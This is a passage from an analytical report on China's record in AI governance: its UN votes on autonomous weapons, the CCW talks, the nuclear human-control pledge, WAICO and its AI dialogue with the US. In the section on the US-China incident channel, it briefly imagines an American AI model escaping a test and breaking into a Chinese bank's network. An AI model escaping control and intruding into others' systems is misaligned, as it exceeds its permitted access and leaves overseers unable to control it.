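| November 2023 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
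| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | About 60 countries joined | Declined |
| November 2025 | Resolution on military AI | 163–5–5 | In favor |
| November 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Not among the nine against |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 35 of 85 countries signed | Declined |
| October 2026 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Abstained |

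The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons was mild. It stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained.

One possible explanation is China's preference for Geneva, where the CCW meets. The Assembly's next resolution, in 2024, provided for talks in New York that included all states for the first time, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* noted. China had reason to be wary of this process if it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

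That explanation is much weaker for the vote on 29 October 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the resolution called on the CCW, China's preferred forum, to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The quoted request did not specify a binding treaty. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. 日本時事新聞 reported that China abstained.

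China may have wanted to avoid prejudging talks that required consensus, thought conditions were still not mature, or wanted to avoid rules on weapons it is developing. The vote is consistent with all three explanations, but it shows that China was unwilling to endorse immediate negotiations even in the forum it prefers.

China was more supportive on military AI in general. According to the United Nations roll call, it voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole and for several paragraphs that the United States and Russia voted against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now warned of "a global governance regime". The 2025 resolution encouraged governments to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day exchange of views in 2026. China's vote was consistent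 with its position papers but did not commit it to giving up any weapon.

At the REAIM summits, by contrast, China joined the call to action in 2023 but declined the more detailed blueprint in 2024 and the declaration in 2026. The United States joined the first two but also declined the third.

Li Chijiang told the 2026 summit that China would not take part in an AI arms race but would advance "military intelligentization", its term for bringing AI into its armed forces. The ministry's account of his remarks, which Geopolitechs reproduced, includes no reason why China refused the declaration.

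Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave three reasons: the declaration's principles, such as "responsible use", were vague; the framework could preserve Western countries' technological lead; and China needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. The complaint about vagueness is hard to take seriously when China's own papers rely on "AI for good". The other two reasons are more convincing, and the last is unusually frank, but Jin was not speaking for the ministry. A preference for the UN cannot be the whole explanation, because China joined REAIM's first text even though REAIM was already outside the UN.

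### Human control of nuclear weapons

China made its clearest commitment on military AI in November 2024, when Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao (2026) calls this "a clear red line".

The line still allows AI to analyze satellite images, warn of an attack or recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might accept its advice. The two presidents created no way to check compliance. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects mistrust and secrecy to limit further progress. He suggests that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle, and then promote it together at the UN.

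A year after the Xi-Biden meeting, the First Committee voted on a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. According to the United nations, nine countries voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States. China was the only one of the five established nuclear powers that did not vote against it. This fits China's commitment, although countries that voted against the resolution did not necessarily oppose human control, since the text also looked ahead to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

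### What China accepted in Geneva in 2026

After 30 days of meetings over three years, the CCW's experts adopted a more detailed text on autonomous weapons, their final report, by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes these weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

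The loitering munition would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the report, even with a recall button. China had joined the consensus on this description, which is much broader than its own five characteristics. The report calls for responsible human command, limits on targets, area and duration, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, but it does not ban the weapons it describes. It also rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

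At that meeting, held the week after the experts finished, China welcomed the report and supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. It hoped the coming review conference would agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate". China did not support Russia's view that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, or Austria's call for negotiations on a binding protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW.

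The review conference opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

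Governments endorsed the experts' report and told the group to develop an instrument by consensus. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when they are also to recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. This is progress, because their previous task was only to prepare elements for an instrument, but any member can still block the result.

China accepted this outcome, which was close to what it had requested in September. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome and does not mention China. The summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) does not mention China either, and refers to opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so China's absence from these accounts does not prove that it stayed out of the dispute.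 Because Russia objected to "negotiate", China did not have to show whether it would have accepted the word.

### Where the papers and the choices agree

China's conduct matches its position papers most closely on procedure. It asks for multilateral talks and consensus, supports the CCW, and accepted the CCW's work on describing autonomous weapons before negotiating a treaty. It also acted consistently with the papers when it voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI and did not oppose the nuclear resolution.

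The sharpest divergence is over binding rules. China described a possible ban in 2022 and endorsed a future treaty in 2025, but abstained when 163 countries asked the CCW to begin negotiations. The phrase "when the conditions are mature" makes this technically consistent, though it could justify waiting indefinitely. China's appeals for restraint are also in tension with its promise to bring more AI into its own forces, though the 2021 paper accepted that countries would develop advanced weapons.

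The papers and votes reveal very little about the weapons themselves. Diplomats do not command China's armed forces, and none of the texts requires inspections or a list of systems in development. Li promised "policy transparency", which is less than opening weapons programs to outsiders. Even inspecting a drone closely might not show whether it meets China's standard, because its software alone may determine whether an operator can recall or stop it.

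## China's record at the UN, in its new AI organization and with Washington

Chinese officials have argued in the Security Council since 2023 that the United Nations should lead on AI. In 2026 China also founded an AI organization in Shanghai and reopened direct talks with the United States, both outside the UN.

### Three speeches in the Security Council

Britain called the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, raised concerns including privacy, false information and jobs, and said that misuse by terrorists would threaten international peace. He also spoke about losing control of the technology. According to the verbatim record, the Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he wanted ethical principles to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and said people must be able to "press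 the pause button at critical moments".

Zhang also complained, without naming the United States, about "certain developed countries" that built exclusive clubs and obstructed other countries' technology. The American representative, who spoke next, did not mention China by name but told the Council that no government should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

The United States called another meeting on 19 December 2024, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, said much less than Zhang about AI in general escaping human control, although he wanted military systems kept under human control. He warned of arms races, hacking and data fraud. He also called for respect for human rights, which Zhang had not mentioned. In the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, Fu objects to "small enclaves with high walls", a reference to "small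 yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for its technology controls.

Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the third meeting, which South Korea convened on 24 September 2025. He said the Council was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

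| Meeting | Speaker | Dangers he stressed | What he asked for | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun | Terrorist misuse, loss of control, autonomous killing | Guiding principles, a risk warning system, accountable companies | "central coordinating role" |
| December 2024 | Fu Cong | Arms races, hacking, data fraud, spread of military AI | Risk testing, regulation by category, no technology barriers | "main channel" |
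| September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu | Non-traditional security risks, protectionism | Consensus on governance, peaceful and controllable use | "main channel" |

The entries for 2025 come from the ministry's own summary, which is far shorter than a verbatim record, so it is impossible to tell whether Ma or the ministry left out the pause button. The evidence for a change in the role China wanted for the UN is more reliable. Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate, while Fu wanted it to become the "main channel" for governing AI, a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since.

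China also sees more of a role for the Council than Russia does. Russia's ambassador said in December 2024 that the Council was not an appropriate platform for discussing AI. Zhang had suggested that the Council study the use of AI in conflicts and add to the UN's tools for peace. But neither Zhang nor Fu proposed a binding decision.

By 2026 at least one of China's partners was making a similar case against technology controls. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for shared international rules on AI. Pakistan replied that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Roytburg took this to refer to American controls on advanced chips and to rules that would favor a few leading models over open-source ones.

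### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and a one-year deadline

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that suited China's stated preferences. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a place to discuss it. China had been asking for the full participation of developing countries since Zhang's speech in 2023. It supported both bodies, as did many other governments.

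Ma called their creation "a significant step forward" at the Dialogue's launch, the day after he addressed the Security Council. He offered five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centered approach and "real actions". He spoke of rights only as belonging to countries, all of which he said have "the right to AI development". When Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 July 2026, his priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Ma's speech at the launch had discussed capacity at length but had not mentioned safety, human rights or transparency. He had told the Security Council a day earlier that AI should be secure and controllable, so the omission probably reflects what he wanted from the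 Dialogue.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of verifying risks, and accountability for companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

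China does not seem to have replied publicly, but its earlier statements suggest where it would agree. In July Xi Jinping called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date", as Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's AI coordinator, quoted him in Xi'an. In September a reporter asked ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Guo called for a global framework and prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also pointed to the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before with an updated classification of risks.

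Independent oversight would be harder for China to accept. Its 2025 Governance Action Plan proposed that countries recognize each other's safety assessments, which could leave national authorities to do the assessing. Guterres's version could let outsiders examine Chinese models, and China, which emphasizes sovereignty, could easily object to that. Reaching consensus is also slow, which could make a one-year deadline hard to meet.

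For now, American opposition spares China from having to decide whether to accept a global framework for AI. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Beijing's support for a framework may be sincere, but while Washington refuses, China runs little risk of having to live under one.

### WAICO from proposal to ratification

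China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai AI conference. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting others to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026 Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with representatives of 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy head of the presidential office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Six of the 29 founders belong to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization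 Established* (2026) lists them as Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Assistant Minister Liu Bin witnessed five of the signings, and the other three countries were Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November Guo put the number of founding members at 38, so one more country presumably signed with less publicity.

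Guo's figure comes from *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a ministry briefing. At the briefing, Guo also announced that the Standing Committee of China's legislature had ratified the agreement. He described China as "taking the lead" in ratification, which suggests that few if any other members had completed it. He said China would now work to get the organization physically running. Xi had declared in July that WAICO had come into being, but in November it still seems to have lacked a working office.

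Nearly four times as many governments sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building as have joined WAICO. Joining requires more than sponsoring a resolution, since a member signs a treaty and may have to pay for an office in Shanghai. Some governments may also be waiting to see what the organization does.

They have little to go on. The ministry's account of the agreement covers WAICO's aims, its headquarters and its respect for the purposes of the UN Charter. It gives no details of four matters that would show how much control China has:

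- **Organs.** Whoever appoints the head and the staff will have a large say in the daily work.
- **Voting.** Decisions by consensus would give every member a veto, while majority voting would reward whoever could gather the most allies.
- **Funding.** If China paid most of the budget, it could have great influence even with a single vote.
- **Entry into force.** Treaties of this kind usually take effect after a set number of ratifications, and the ministry has not said how many WAICO needs.

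The planned functions are somewhat clearer. The RCC lists harmonizing technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Guo put practical cooperation and training for developing countries first. A training center in Shanghai would mostly extend what China already offers. Common standards would matter more commercially, because companies that already build to a standard have an advantage when other countries adopt it.

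### Whether WAICO competes with the UN

Critics can fairly call WAICO a China-led body outside the UN. China proposed it, hosts it and moved early to ratify it, and Xi called it "a major move by China". The ministry describes it as an "independent" intergovernmental organization, so it is not a UN agency. Roytburg presents it as a coalition China is building and a pitch to developing countries that AI should be shared rather than dominated by a few American companies.

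Chinese officials reply that WAICO supports the UN. In September 2025, Ma hoped for "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue, and Sun listed WAICO among the "international public goods" that China provides. They can also point to Guterres, who attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

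The secretary-general's welcome carries some weight, since he could have stayed away if he saw WAICO as a rival to the UN. But tracing WAICO back to a Chinese initiative is mild praise, and it gives the organization no place in the UN system. In the same speech he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China could take that as criticism of Washington, but it would apply equally to WAICO, which most UN members have not joined.

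Working outside the UN does not prove bad faith either. Western governments have set AI principles in much smaller groups, and WAICO is open to countries that those groups leave out. China is easier to criticize for inconsistency, because it has spent years asking others to stop forming their own groups. Its best answer to that criticism is that anyone may join WAICO.

If WAICO trains officials and helps countries share models, it will overlap mainly with China's own workshops. But if it writes standards and presents them to the UN as the developing world's position, its members will arrive at the Global Dialogue with a text already agreed in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution "shaping the future of global AI". That ambition goes beyond training and is harder to reconcile with keeping the UN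 as the main channel.

### Talks with Washington

China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in the first government talks on AI with the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed under President Joe Biden, but he and Xi discussed AI again that November in Lima, where they made their agreement on nuclear weapons. Fu told the Security Council a month later that the two leaders had also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems. In May 2026, after Trump visited China, Beijing announced a new government dialogue on AI.

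That dialogue began with the September talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Global Times reported that the talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

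The proposal became an agreement during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

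An incident channel could be useful even between governments that agree on little else. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's network. A quick warning from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack. But the warning would also reveal that an American company had lost control of its model, so each side has a reason to stay quiet unless the rules are clear. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

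Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". But hours later Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi's remark is much closer to what Chinese diplomats have told the UN since 2023, and Trump's description of China's position should not count as evidence of Chinese policy.

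They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

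By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place, or who would lead it. It may have happened quietly or been delayed. China had therefore obtained a dialogue and the promise of a channel, but not the looser chip controls that Roytburg describes as one of Xi's top requests in September.

### The ministry's share, and Guo's answer

The foreign ministry lost the lead on talks with the United States when they moved to the trade channel. The change benefits China in that the officials who discuss AI safety can also bargain over chips, but a dispute over tariffs could delay work on AI incidents.

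Trump put his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of the American side, and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart, so China may have made the change simply to match him, not just as a judgment on the foreign ministry. The ministry may also have had people in the room. The staffing of the incident channel will be better evidence of the ministry's role, since a cyber incident could as easily go to the Cyberspace Administration or the armed forces as to diplomats.

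The ministry still explains the policy in public. On 28 September a reporter suggested to Guo that a two-country mechanism was closer to the American model, and asked whether it marked a shift in China's position and whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI. Guo said that China "consistently maintains" that the UN should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, and called this an important way to advance AI for good globally. His reported answer does not directly address whether the dialogue is a sufficient framework.

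His main point holds up reasonably well. China talked to the United States about AI in 2024 while promoting its own resolution at the UN, so combining bilateral talks with UN diplomacy is not new. Two governments can also warn each other about accidents without setting rules for other countries.

In October, Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss global rules together, which is harder to reconcile with this answer. Fu had told the Security Council in December 2024 that China firmly opposed a small number of countries writing rules and imposing them on others. The two statements are compatible if Wang meant that China and the United States would take ideas to the UN. But if he meant that they would settle the rules first, smaller countries could make the same complaint about China.
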